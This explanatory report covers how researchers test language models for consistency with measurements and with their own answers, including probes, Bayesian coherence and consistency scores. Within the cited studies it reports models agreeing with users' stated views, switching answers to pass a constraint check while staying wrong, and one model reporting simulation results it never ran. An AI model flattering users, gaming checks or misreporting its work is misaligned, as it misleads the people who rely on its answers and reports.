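# Internal consistency of language models with established empirical findings

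## What does it mean for a language model to be consistent with a measurement?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions that scientists have already settled by measurement, such as how far a planet is from the Sun or whether a drug lowers blood pressure. A planet's distance from the Sun determines the length of its year, so if a model gives the right distance but the wrong year, anyone with the formula can catch the error. Researchers use such connections to test models. They compare a model's answers with measured values, with its other answers, and with the numbers it computes internally on its way to an answer. They also check whether the errors tend in one direction, which can be a sign of bias acquired in training.

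Some of these tests need no answer key. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, give the example of a model that reads a scale bar of 100 nanometres on a microscope image and then reports a feature 10 micrometres across, a hundred times as long as the bar. If the image is only a few bar lengths wide, a feature that size could not fit in it.

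### Language models, activations and probes

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, describe language models as "probabilistic word prediction machines". Given some text, a model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It answers a question by continuing the text in this way. If someone asks how far Jupiter is from the Sun, the program produces "5.2 times as far as the Earth" because those words are likely to follow the question.

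The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal settings, called weights, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The text includes textbooks with the right figures for Jupiter, but also superseded tables, students' mistakes and press reports of single studies. Pretraining rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Developers then tune the model on examples of good replies and on the preferences of human raters, which turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. Tuning can make answers less accurate as well as more accurate. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites evidence that tuned models tend to agree with whatever position a user has expressed, probably because raters preferred agreeable replies.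 A wrong answer about a measurement may therefore come from the text or from the tuning, and the answer alone does not show which.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record if they have access to the model's weights. A probe is a small second model, usually linear, trained to read some property from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by its own weight and adds up the results. To train a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model many statements known to be true or false, records the activations for each, and finds the probe weights that best separate the two groups. If those weights also separate statements that weren't used in the fitting, they define a truth direction in the space of activations, along which true and false statements separate.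 The same technique can recover a quantity, such as a planet's period, instead of a true-or-false label.

Sokol and colleagues mention work in which probes, which are simple classifiers, could detect what a model attributes to different characters in a story, but it is less clear what such a success proves. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) cautions against quickly concluding that a model represents the world because its internals structurally match the world. An internal quantity that rises steadily from Mercury to Neptune might encode distance from the Sun, or it might only reflect the order in which books list the planets.

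### What a finding implies, and on what assumptions

An established finding is a measured result, with a stated uncertainty, that researchers have reproduced well enough to use as a standard of comparison. An implied claim is a statement that follows from an established finding together with stated background assumptions. These assumptions are easy to forget, and even a simple case such as Kepler's third law needs many of them.

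UNLV's *Kepler's third law*, a teaching page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, states the law in its simplest units:

T² = a³

Here T is a planet's orbital period in years, and a is its mean distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's. For Jupiter, astronomers put a at 5.204. The cube of 5.204 is 140.9, and the square root of that gives a period of about 11.87 years, compared with the measured 11.86.

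The formula holds only in those units. With kilometres and days, it needs a constant in front. It also rests on a theory that Isaac Newton later supplied, and Newton's version includes the masses that Kepler's leaves out. McGraw Hill's *Kepler's Third Law* (2019) gives the full relation as (M + m)T² = a³, where M is the mass of the star and m the mass of the planet, both in multiples of the Sun's mass. Kepler's form assumes that the star has the same mass as the Sun and that the planet's mass is negligible. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and including it shortens the predicted year by about two days, which closes roughly half of the small gap between prediction and measurement. The star's mass has a much larger effect. A planet 5.2 astronomical units from a star of 2.2 solar masses would complete its orbit in 8 years, so a pair of answers that is plainly wrong for Jupiter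 could be right for a planet orbiting another star.

Outside astronomy, the assumptions are harder to list, and sometimes nobody knows them all. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, point out that any study covers only some of the possible subjects, treatments, outcomes and settings, and that theory has to fill the gaps. Their example is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which showed that the vagus nerve releases a substance that inhibits the heart. Loewi and others later failed to repeat it. Much later it emerged that he had originally used winter frogs, and that a frog's heart responds much less readily to the substance in summer, so the result had depended on an unstated assumption about the season.

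Definitions are also among the assumptions. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing compounds has lower energy, but computed energies are imprecise, so researchers often accept crystals whose computed energy is slightly too high. Kurban and colleagues compared a strict and a looser definition on 3,000 entries from the Materials Project, a public database of computed material properties. The database's own strict label and a tolerance of 0.05 electronvolts per atom gave different results for 571 crystals, or 19.0%. A model that labels one of those 571 stable is right by one definition and wrong by the other. So when an answer conflicts with an implied claim, either the answer or one of the assumptions may be wrong. For the planets of the Solar System, the assumptions are secure enough to conclude that the answer is wrong.

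### Answers, measurements and activations

Suppose someone asks a model how far Jupiter is from the Sun and, in a separate conversation, how long Jupiter takes to orbit the Sun. Three pairs of answers show how agreement with measurement can differ from agreement between the answers.

| Distance answered | Period answered | a³ | T² | Do the answers fit each other? | Do they fit Jupiter's measured orbit? |
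|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 11.9 | 140.6 | 141.6 | Yes, within rounding | Yes |
| 5.2 | 8 | 140.6 | 64 | No | Distance only |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 | Yes | Neither |

External consistency is agreement between a model's answers and an established finding. Internal consistency is agreement among the model's own answers, whether or not they are true. The answers 5.2 and 11.9 are consistent in both senses. The cube of 5.2 does not exactly equal the square of 11.9, but 5.2 could be rounded from any distance between 5.15 and 5.25, which corresponds to periods from about 11.7 to 12.0 years, a range that includes 11.9. Anyone who runs a check like this has to choose a tolerance.

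If a model says that Jupiter is 5.2 astronomical units from the Sun and takes 8 years to orbit it, a tester can use Kepler's third law to conclude that at least one answer is false without looking up Jupiter. A distance of 5.2 astronomical units implies a period of 11.9 years, while a period of 8 years implies a distance of 4 astronomical units, so the tester needs the measured orbit to determine that the period is wrong. If the model instead answers 4 astronomical units and 8 years, both answers are false, but they satisfy the law because a body at that distance from the Sun would take 8 years to orbit it.

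The same distinction applies where no formula is involved. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked models about linked statements such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings", and measured accuracy separately from logical coherence. The next section covers formal scores for such checks.

Kurban and colleagues measured the gap between physically admissible answers and accurate ones. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on several kinds of materials data. One task was to read the position of a peak from an X-ray diffraction pattern, which records the angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays. An answer counted as consistent if it lay within half a degree of an angle at which that crystal can produce a peak, and as accurate only if it came within a tenth of a degree. Across all combinations of model and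 task, the consistency and accuracy results differed on an average of 22.2% of items. Part of that difference comes from the tolerances themselves, because a loose tolerance will always pass some answers that a strict one fails.

A second experiment in the same work is harder to explain away. The models were told when an answer violated a physical constraint and could revise it up to twice. Consistency rose for all four models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 37.3% of answers to 63.9%. After the revisions, though, only 29.8% of the diffraction answers were accurate, and only 9.9% of the answers about Raman spectra, which also have peaks to read. Most of the improvement came from models switching to values that passed the check but were still wrong, much like changing "5.2 and 8" to "4 and 8". Training a model to avoid contradictions could likewise make its answers consistent without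 making them correct.

A model's answers can also be compared with its activations. Suppose a probe that reads orbital periods from a model's activations works well on other bodies in the Solar System. For Jupiter, the probe gives 11.9 years, but the model answers 8 however the question is worded. Researchers call this hidden knowledge, meaning correct information that a probe can read from a model's activations but that a questioner cannot obtain from its answers. If the probe also gives 8, there is no sign of hidden knowledge, and the model has most likely learned a wrong figure. If the probe gives 8 and the model answers 11.9, the more likely explanation is a faulty probe.

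A probe can easily seem to reveal hidden knowledge that isn't in the model's activations. For example, the activations might encode only Jupiter's distance from the Sun, 5.2 AU, and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to raise it to the power of 1.5 to get the orbital period. Kepler's law would then be encoded in the probe. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, which are much less able to perform such calculations themselves.

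One wrong period is little evidence of systematic bias, which means errors that lean in one direction across many items, beyond what chance, difficulty and base rates explain. The base rate is how often each answer is correct across the test items, and it can make a model look knowledgeable or biased when it is neither. In the crystal task of Kurban and colleagues, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 81 of 82 unstable materials correctly and none of the 8 stable ones. Its accuracy was 90%, while a program that always answered "unstable" would have scored 91%.

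### Which findings are firm enough

A measurement used to judge a model's answers needs a stated uncertainty, because without one nobody can tell whether an answer of 11.9 disagrees with a measurement of 11.86. It also needs independent replication. Nosek and Errington define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about an earlier claim, so a failure must lower confidence in the claim just as a success raises it. Replication by another team with another method is the most valuable, because a repeat with the same apparatus can repeat the same mistake. When there are many studies, a meta-analysis combines them into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This averages out chance errors, but it doesn't correct a flaw that all the studies share or the bias that results if journals tend to publish only positive results.

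Physicists have an equivalent of meta-analysis for the fundamental constants. A committee called CODATA periodically fits all the available theory and data together and publishes recommended values. These values can still be wrong, as happened with the radius of the proton.

According to the magazine Physics World, the first official value of the proton's charge radius, in 2002, drew on two kinds of experiment that seemed to agree within their error bars: scattering electrons off protons, and measuring the frequencies at which hydrogen absorbs or emits light. The recommended values in the Particle Data Group's *p CHARGE RADIUS*, a table of published measurements, then barely changed for more than a decade. They were 0.8750 ± 0.0068 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre) in the 2002 adjustment, 0.8775 ± 0.0051 in 2010 and 0.8751 ± 0.0061 in 2014. The value in the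 2022 adjustment is 0.84075 ± 0.00064, about 4% lower than in 2014. The difference is more than five times the uncertainty stated in 2014.

The change began with experiments on muonic hydrogen, in which a muon replaces the electron. Because the muon is heavier, the proton's size affects the atom's energy levels about ten thousand times more, and the first measurement, in 2010, gave a proton radius of 0.84184 fm. Experiments on ordinary hydrogen disagreed among themselves for years afterwards. *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues, 2026) then reported 0.8406 ± 0.0015 fm from ordinary hydrogen, which matches the muonic value and lies 5.5 standard deviations from the value recommended in 2014. Some tension remains, and the Particle Data Group notes that the 2022 adjustment leaves out the electron-scattering data because physicists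 do not agree on how to analyse them.

Researchers in these experiments calculate the radius from other measurements. Maisenbacher and colleagues measured a frequency and converted it to a radius using the values of other constants and the equations of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. The finding itself therefore depends on background assumptions, as do the conclusions drawn from it.

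The old value of the proton radius had a stated uncertainty, support from more than one method and a formal synthesis behind it, and it was still wrong. Meeting those criteria lowers the risk that a reference value is wrong but doesn't eliminate it. Tests of language models should therefore give a date for each finding they use. A model that gives the proton radius as 0.877 femtometres may be accurately repeating what reference works printed in 2012, but a test that uses the current value as its answer key will mark this as an error. Any claim that a model is biased has to rule out, among other explanations, errors in the reference values themselves.

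Published findings are less certain in the social sciences. The SCORE programme, a collaboration of 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026), set out to measure how far published results can be trusted. As part of it, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of the claims, or 55.1%. Counted by paper, the rate was 49.3%. The replications also found much smaller effects, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

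Some of that decline was to be expected, because the team chose only positive results, and effects selected that way tend to shrink when replicated. The replication rate also depends on what counts as success, and thirteen criteria gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. By most of these criteria, though, a single published paper in these fields is an unreliable standard for judging a model, and a model that contradicts one may well be right. A careful tester would use findings that have survived replication or meta-analysis, and would trust questions about the direction of an effect more than questions about its size.

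### Whether a model believes its answers

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model that answers "11.9 years" can literally be said to believe that Jupiter's year lasts 11.9 years. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets out the main positions. On the usual account, a belief is an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. Representationalists locate this attitude in an internal representation, while dispositionalists define it by how the believer behaves. No theory is generally accepted, and applying any of them to a machine is controversial.

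*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that developers train these models from start to finish to predict tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. It argues that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens. On this sceptical view, a model that outputs 5.2 and 11.9 has at most a belief about which digits tend to follow the word "Jupiter".

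Betz and Richardson studied the matter experimentally by training small models from scratch on an artificial language that could express only orderings, such as one item ranking above another. At first, the degrees of belief they extracted from the models broke the rules of logic and probability. After further training on texts the models had generated, the degrees of belief became more coherent, and the models adjusted them to new evidence in rough agreement with probability theory. The experiment shows that word prediction can produce something with much of the structure of rational belief. It does not address the sceptic's point about subject matter, because the artificial language describes only abstract orderings, not physical objects such as planets.

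Another reply, interpretationism, drops the search for inner states and holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turns this view into a test. Smolin and Wilder gave a model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From one group of answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest.

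This worked well for the most capable models, whose predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Weak models did much worse. Rewording the same choice as a bet also shifted their decisions, an effect largely absent in the strongest model. Asking a strong model for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of the full method, which is encouraging for efforts to measure what a model holds by asking it.

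Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also found that some of what looks like belief depends more on the conversation than on the model. When they had two models reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce first.

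Experiments on consistency do not require settling this dispute. Ward and colleagues borrow a behavioural criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms it when asked. Sokol and colleagues use a stricter criterion, requiring the model to endorse the claim, offer reasons for it and draw inferences from it. This report uses a definition close to theirs, in which a belief is a stable disposition to answer and reason as if a claim were true, with no assumption about consciousness. A model's credence is the probability it assigns to a claim, whether the model states it or a researcher computes it from the output probabilities or estimates it by applying a probe to the activations.

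By this definition, a model can give the right answer without holding the belief. Suppose a model is asked how long Jupiter's year is, and then how many times Jupiter orbits the Sun in an 83-year human life. If it answers 11.9 years and then "about seven", it is reasoning as if the first answer were true. If its second answer is instead "about ten", it has recited 11.9 but calculated with a different figure, close to 8 years.

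## How are a model's answers checked against one another?

Suppose a model says that a planet's year lasts 11.9 Earth years and that the planet completes ten orbits in 83 Earth years. These answers contradict each other, because dividing 83 by ten gives a year of 8.3 Earth years. Every test of internal consistency needs a rule, like this division, to connect the answers. Logic provides rules for claims that are true or false, probability theory for credences, and definitions and physical laws for quantities. A tester asks the model the connected questions, often in separate conversations so that it cannot copy its earlier replies, and then counts the violations or measures their size.

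### Negation, entailment and comparison

To be consistent, a model that accepts a claim must reject its negation, and a model that rejects the claim must accept its negation. Testers have to write the negation carefully. "The drug raises blood pressure" is not the negation of "the drug lowers blood pressure", because a drug may do neither, so a model can consistently reject both.

If A entails B, a model that accepts A must also accept B. "The drug lowers blood pressure by at least 10 points" entails "the drug lowers blood pressure". Many entailments also need a premise that neither sentence states. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, give the example that "Paris is in a European country" entails "France is a European country" only for someone who also holds that Paris is in France. They extend the idea to models that answer differently from one attempt to the next.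 They treat such a model as a mixture of possible views v, each with a probability P(v), and define the probability that f entails g as

P(f ⊨ g) = 1 − Σ P(v), summed over the views in which f is true and g is false.

If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, it follows that the drug lowers blood pressure. If views in which the first claim is true and the second is false have a combined probability of 12%, this entailment holds with probability 0.88. Nobody can list a model's views, so Wu and colleagues estimate this probability indirectly, from how much the model's answers change when the context changes.

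A model can fail an entailment check without holding conflicting facts. Wu and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned "A is B" in training cannot supply A when asked about B. Comparisons produce similar failures. A model that gives the Danube a greater length than the Rhine should also pick the Danube when asked which river is longer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models on such comparisons across ten numerical attributes, including river lengths, populations and atomic numbers. It suggests that larger models may do better as much because they choose better strategies as because they know more.

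In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare quantities in different units, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were nearly equal, and a simple linear formula could predict the models' choices from the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. The models seemed to use a shortcut, weighing these two cues against each other instead of first converting both quantities to the same unit. A model could therefore state both quantities correctly and still contradict itself about which is greater.

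### Coherent probabilities

When a model gives credences instead of yes-or-no answers, the rules of probability apply.

- **Normalisation:** the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another and cover every case must sum to 1. A trial can find that a drug reduces deaths, increases them or makes no difference, so credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 are incoherent because they sum to 1.1.
- **Monotonicity:** if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Warming of more than 2°C by 2050 cannot be more probable than warming of more than 1.5°C.
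- **Extensionality:** two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. A model that gives a sample a 70% chance of exceeding 100°C must also give it a 70% chance of exceeding 212°F.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that anyone who breaks these rules of probability can be made to lose money. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes must occur, and someone gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, treating each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if that outcome occurs. The two tickets together cost 1.1 but pay only 1, so anyone who buys both loses 0.1 whichever outcome occurs. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

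Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They used ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future political, economic, technological and social events, to build ten scenarios for each of the three rules. When they asked for each probability in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of its scenarios. When they asked for all the related probabilities in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma.

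Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of probabilities that persists between conversations. Separate conversations are the better test of belief as a stable disposition, because within one conversation a model can adjust its second answer to fit its first. The count of violations does not measure their size. Credences of 0.50 and 0.51 for an event and its negation break normalisation, and small random variation between conversations is enough to produce them.

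### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects a model's credences before and after it sees some evidence. In its simplest form,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if one hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the other were. Suppose a model gives even odds that a drug works, and also says that a certain trial result is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. After seeing that result, the model should give odds of 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.8. If it says 0.6 instead, it has moved in the right direction but not far enough by its own figures. On a logarithmic scale the expected change is ln 4 = 1.39 and the observed change is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, or 29% of the expected one.

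Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made this comparison 6,460 times for each of a range of models from five families. In one example, the two hypotheses were that the speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence was a remark about preferring to read social observers. They calculated every quantity from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words, using a fresh copy of the conversation each time. Their score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between expected and observed changes:

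BCC = Corr(ln likelihood ratio, ln posterior odds − ln prior odds).

The scores rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion weights. Across all the models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.906. Among the models tested, larger ones tended to update more closely to Bayes' rule. The sample included no models larger than that Qwen model and none that had been trained further after pretraining.

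A correlation can be high even if every update is too small, though. A model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score of 1. All the models that Imran and colleagues tested moved too little on average. The slope of observed against expected changes, which should be 1, was 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 0.48 for any of the models whose slopes they tabulated. The choice of score may also explain why their results conflict with those of Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who in 2023 found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect the results conflict because the earlier score measured the size of errors, which can penalise models that make more confident predictions.

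More recent models do much better if they can work through the calculation. Filbry and colleagues had models play twenty questions with 40 hidden animals, and compared each model's overall probabilities with those implied by its own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer. When models answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning steps, the two sets of probabilities diverged after a few questions. With reasoning, all three models tested in both modes improved, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In an artificial protein-classification task with known probabilities, reasoning models computed the right answer almost exactly. In a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it matched the correct solution closely once it could execute code. Some violations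 of Bayes' rule are therefore failures of calculation, and are weak evidence about what the model believes.

Models asked for likelihoods may also answer zero, which can make the likelihood ratio infinite. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked how probable a piece of evidence would be if a person were a pilot, and how probable if the person were a flight attendant. Models usually answered zero for the flight attendant. The ratio was infinite in at least 98% of GPT-4o's cases and 91% of Claude's, compared with about 24% for human participants, so the planned comparison of ratios could not go ahead for either model.

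A related condition, the martingale property, requires a model's current credence to equal the expected value of its future credences. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question several times in a row, its answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The same condition can also test for confirmation bias, which a later section covers.

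### Quantities that determine one another

Suppose a tester asks a model about one country in three separate conversations. The model gives an annual output of 500 billion dollars, a population of 20 million and an output per head of 31,000 dollars (the figures are invented). The first two answers imply 25,000 dollars per head. The log residual measures the disagreement:

r = ln(stated value ÷ implied value) = ln(31,000 ÷ 25,000) = ln 1.24 = 0.22

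A residual of zero means perfect agreement. The logarithm gives errors in both directions equal weight, so a stated value too low by the same factor would give −0.22.

As with Jupiter's distance and period, the mismatch does not show which answer is wrong. Either an output of 620 billion dollars or a population of about 16 million would remove it. All the answers might even be correct, because economists calculate output per head both at market exchange rates and after adjusting for local prices, and the two figures can differ by a factor of two. The questions therefore have to specify the year, the currency and the price basis. A tester can then repeat the check for many countries. Random errors should scatter the residuals around zero, while an average well above zero for one group of countries would mean that at least one of the three kinds of answer is systematically too high or too low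 for that group.

Published tests of this kind are rare. No study appears to have checked totals, populations and per-head figures against one another in this way, although a few come close.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tests whether a model's estimate for a whole population equals the weighted sum of its estimates for the parts. If 60% of adults live in cities, and a model puts support for some policy at 50% in cities and 30% elsewhere, it should put overall support at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42%. The study found that models widely fail such checks, and that totals calculated from the subgroup estimates often matched human reference data better than the models' direct estimates did. The direct estimates apparently left out relevant information that the models had about the subgroups.

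*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) made the check almost by accident, when it had several models calculate a ratio whose denominator was the number of words in a text. The word counts that the models reported, or that their ratios implied, ranged from about a tenth to more than twice the true number. DeepSeek's model reported dividing the number of characters by 4.5. Replacing the models' word counts with the true one raised the average rank correlation between different models' ratios from 0.23 to 0.47, so a large part of the disagreement had come from the denominator.

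A tester can also ask a model to write a question whose answer is a given number, and then to answer that question. In *Reverse Question Answering* (2024), most models failed to recover the original number, with GPT-4o as the exception. The error was usually in the question, and models sometimes answered the faulty question correctly.

### Neighbour-consistency belief

Checks on single pairs of answers can be combined into a score for a whole fact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, argue that a model holds a fact firmly only if it also gets the surrounding facts right. Their neighbour-consistency belief score, or NCB, is

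NCB = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is how often the model answers the target question correctly over repeated attempts, and p₁ to pₘ are the same frequencies for m related questions. Suppose a model always gives Jupiter's year correctly, but gets three neighbouring questions right 90%, 80% and 40% of the time. The score is the cube root of 0.288, or 0.66. Because the frequencies are multiplied, one neighbour that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

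Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts, split equally among science, arts, social sciences and sports, with an average of nearly eight neighbours each. They then put the models under pressure, for example by showing them other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. In a pilot experiment with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, such pressure cut its accuracy to 33.8%. Asking a question repeatedly had evidently revealed little about how firmly the model held its answer.

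The neighbour score (NCB) was better at predicting which correct answers the models would keep. In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues again used only facts that the models had always answered correctly, and compared the top and bottom 35% by NCB. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.0% of its accuracy on the high-scoring facts and 25.7% on the low-scoring ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3 lost 11.3% and 22.6%, and the other two models showed similar gaps.

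The score counts only correct answers, so it requires an answer key for the target and for every neighbour. It therefore combines internal and external consistency, and a model whose answers about Jupiter were all false would score zero even if those answers were perfectly coherent.

### Cross-contextual consistency

Wu and colleagues' score needs no answer key. They take a question, put an irrelevant sentence on a similar topic in front of it, and see whether the answers change. A question about how many people visited a palace, for instance, might follow a sentence about tourists at a castle. Cross-contextual consistency, or C3, is

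C3 = 1 − D(answers to the plain question, answers with added context),

where D is a distance between the two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model asked for Jupiter's year answers 11.9 in 90% of attempts and 8 in the other 10%, and that irrelevant sentences about astronomy change this to 60% and 40%. If D is the share of answers that moved, C3 is 0.7. Wu and colleagues mainly use a more elaborate distance that can also compare free text, but a simpler one largely preserved the results.

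They tested 16 models on six benchmarks, collecting 30 answers per question with and without added context, and tested another ten models only on statistics questions. The table gives the chance that a correct answer had a higher score than an incorrect one, averaged over the 16 models. This chance would be 0.5 if the score carried no information about correctness.

| Benchmark | Model's stated confidence | Agreement over repeated attempts | C3 |
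|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.597 |

C3 performed best on every benchmark, though often by only a few hundredths, and none of the methods worked well on the statistics questions. Its advantage was larger on another measure, which compares each score with the actual share of correct answers. On SimpleQA, where the models were usually wrong, the average gap between the two was 0.393 for repeated attempts and 0.166 for C3. Models often repeat a wrong answer when they see the same question again, but they sometimes give a different answer when the context changes.

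### Mutual predictability

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a set of questions and ask how well each answer can be predicted from all the others. The model that makes the predictions acts as a judge, and it can be the model under test or a separate one. For a set D of statements xᵢ with labels yᵢ ("true" or "false"), the mutual predictability is

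P(D) = Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements).

For example, the judge might predict the labels of four statements comparing the lengths of planets' years. If it gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three statements with their labels, the total log probability is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and the judge can only guess, the total is 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77. Labels that reflect a single concept, such as truth, score higher.

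A set in which every statement was labeled "true" would also score high on P(D), which measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues subtract I(D), the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both being labeled "true". The full score is U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D), where α sets the balance between the two terms. Their program starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

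Training a model on labels it had generated in this way worked nearly as well as training it on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 70B classified answers with 90.9% accuracy after training on its own labels and 92.0% after training on the correct ones. On solutions to school mathematics problems, the 8B version reached 77.0% and 78.1%, respectively. An earlier method that used only simple logical consistency reached 63.0% on TruthfulQA, so most of the gain came from predictability.

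Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method could not solve. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and the method did no better than chance. Mutual predictability finds a concept that the model already uses to organise the material, and that concept may not be truth.

### From consistency to truth

Answers that agree are often correct, because there are many possible wrong answers and two errors are unlikely to match. Suppose a tester gets a quantity from a model in two independent ways, each right 70% of the time, with errors spread evenly over ten wrong values. Both give the right value in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and the same wrong value in 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.9%, so answers that agree are right about 98% of the time.

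The calculation assumes that the two routes make their errors independently. If both rely on the same false figure whenever they are wrong, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single answer. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so we should expect shared errors. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows in theory that making a model's answers more coherent improves them when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. That condition fails if the training text is wrong on some subject.

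In experiments with small models, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that taking the majority of a model's repeated answers made results worse on most hard science problems. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a majority vote over 25 attempts will be right only about 15% of the time. Using several different models does not necessarily help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, and found that errors the models shared on the same question limited the benefit of combining them. One of its prompts included an instruction not to drift towards the group, but that cannot remove an error the models already share.

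A model's answers can also agree with one another because they all come from the same outdated source. If its figures for a country's output, population and output per head are all ten years out of date, the log residual is still close to zero and the country passes the test. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), which found models giving different dates for the same event, offers methods for repairing such contradictions. The paper acknowledges that it has no effective method for ensuring that the answers also match reality.

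Making a model more consistent without checking its facts could entrench its errors. Xu and colleagues trained a model to keep newly learned facts stable across different contexts. Its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative method, but they warn that the same training could make a false claim harder to correct. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) uses a score that penalizes a model for consistent errors. The score multiplies the rate of correct answers by their consistency, does the same for wrong answers, and subtracts the second product from the first. A model with 70% correct answers at a consistency of 0.9, and 20% wrong answers at 0.8, would score 0.63 − 0.16 = 0.47. If its wrong answers became perfectly consistent, its score would fall to 0.43.

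A coherent set of answers may reflect something other than truth, which is a danger for research on bias. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used a set of political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political stance. They tested a method related to Wen and colleagues' procedure that takes less compute, along with methods that read activations. Even when they asked for factual accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political stance better than accuracy.

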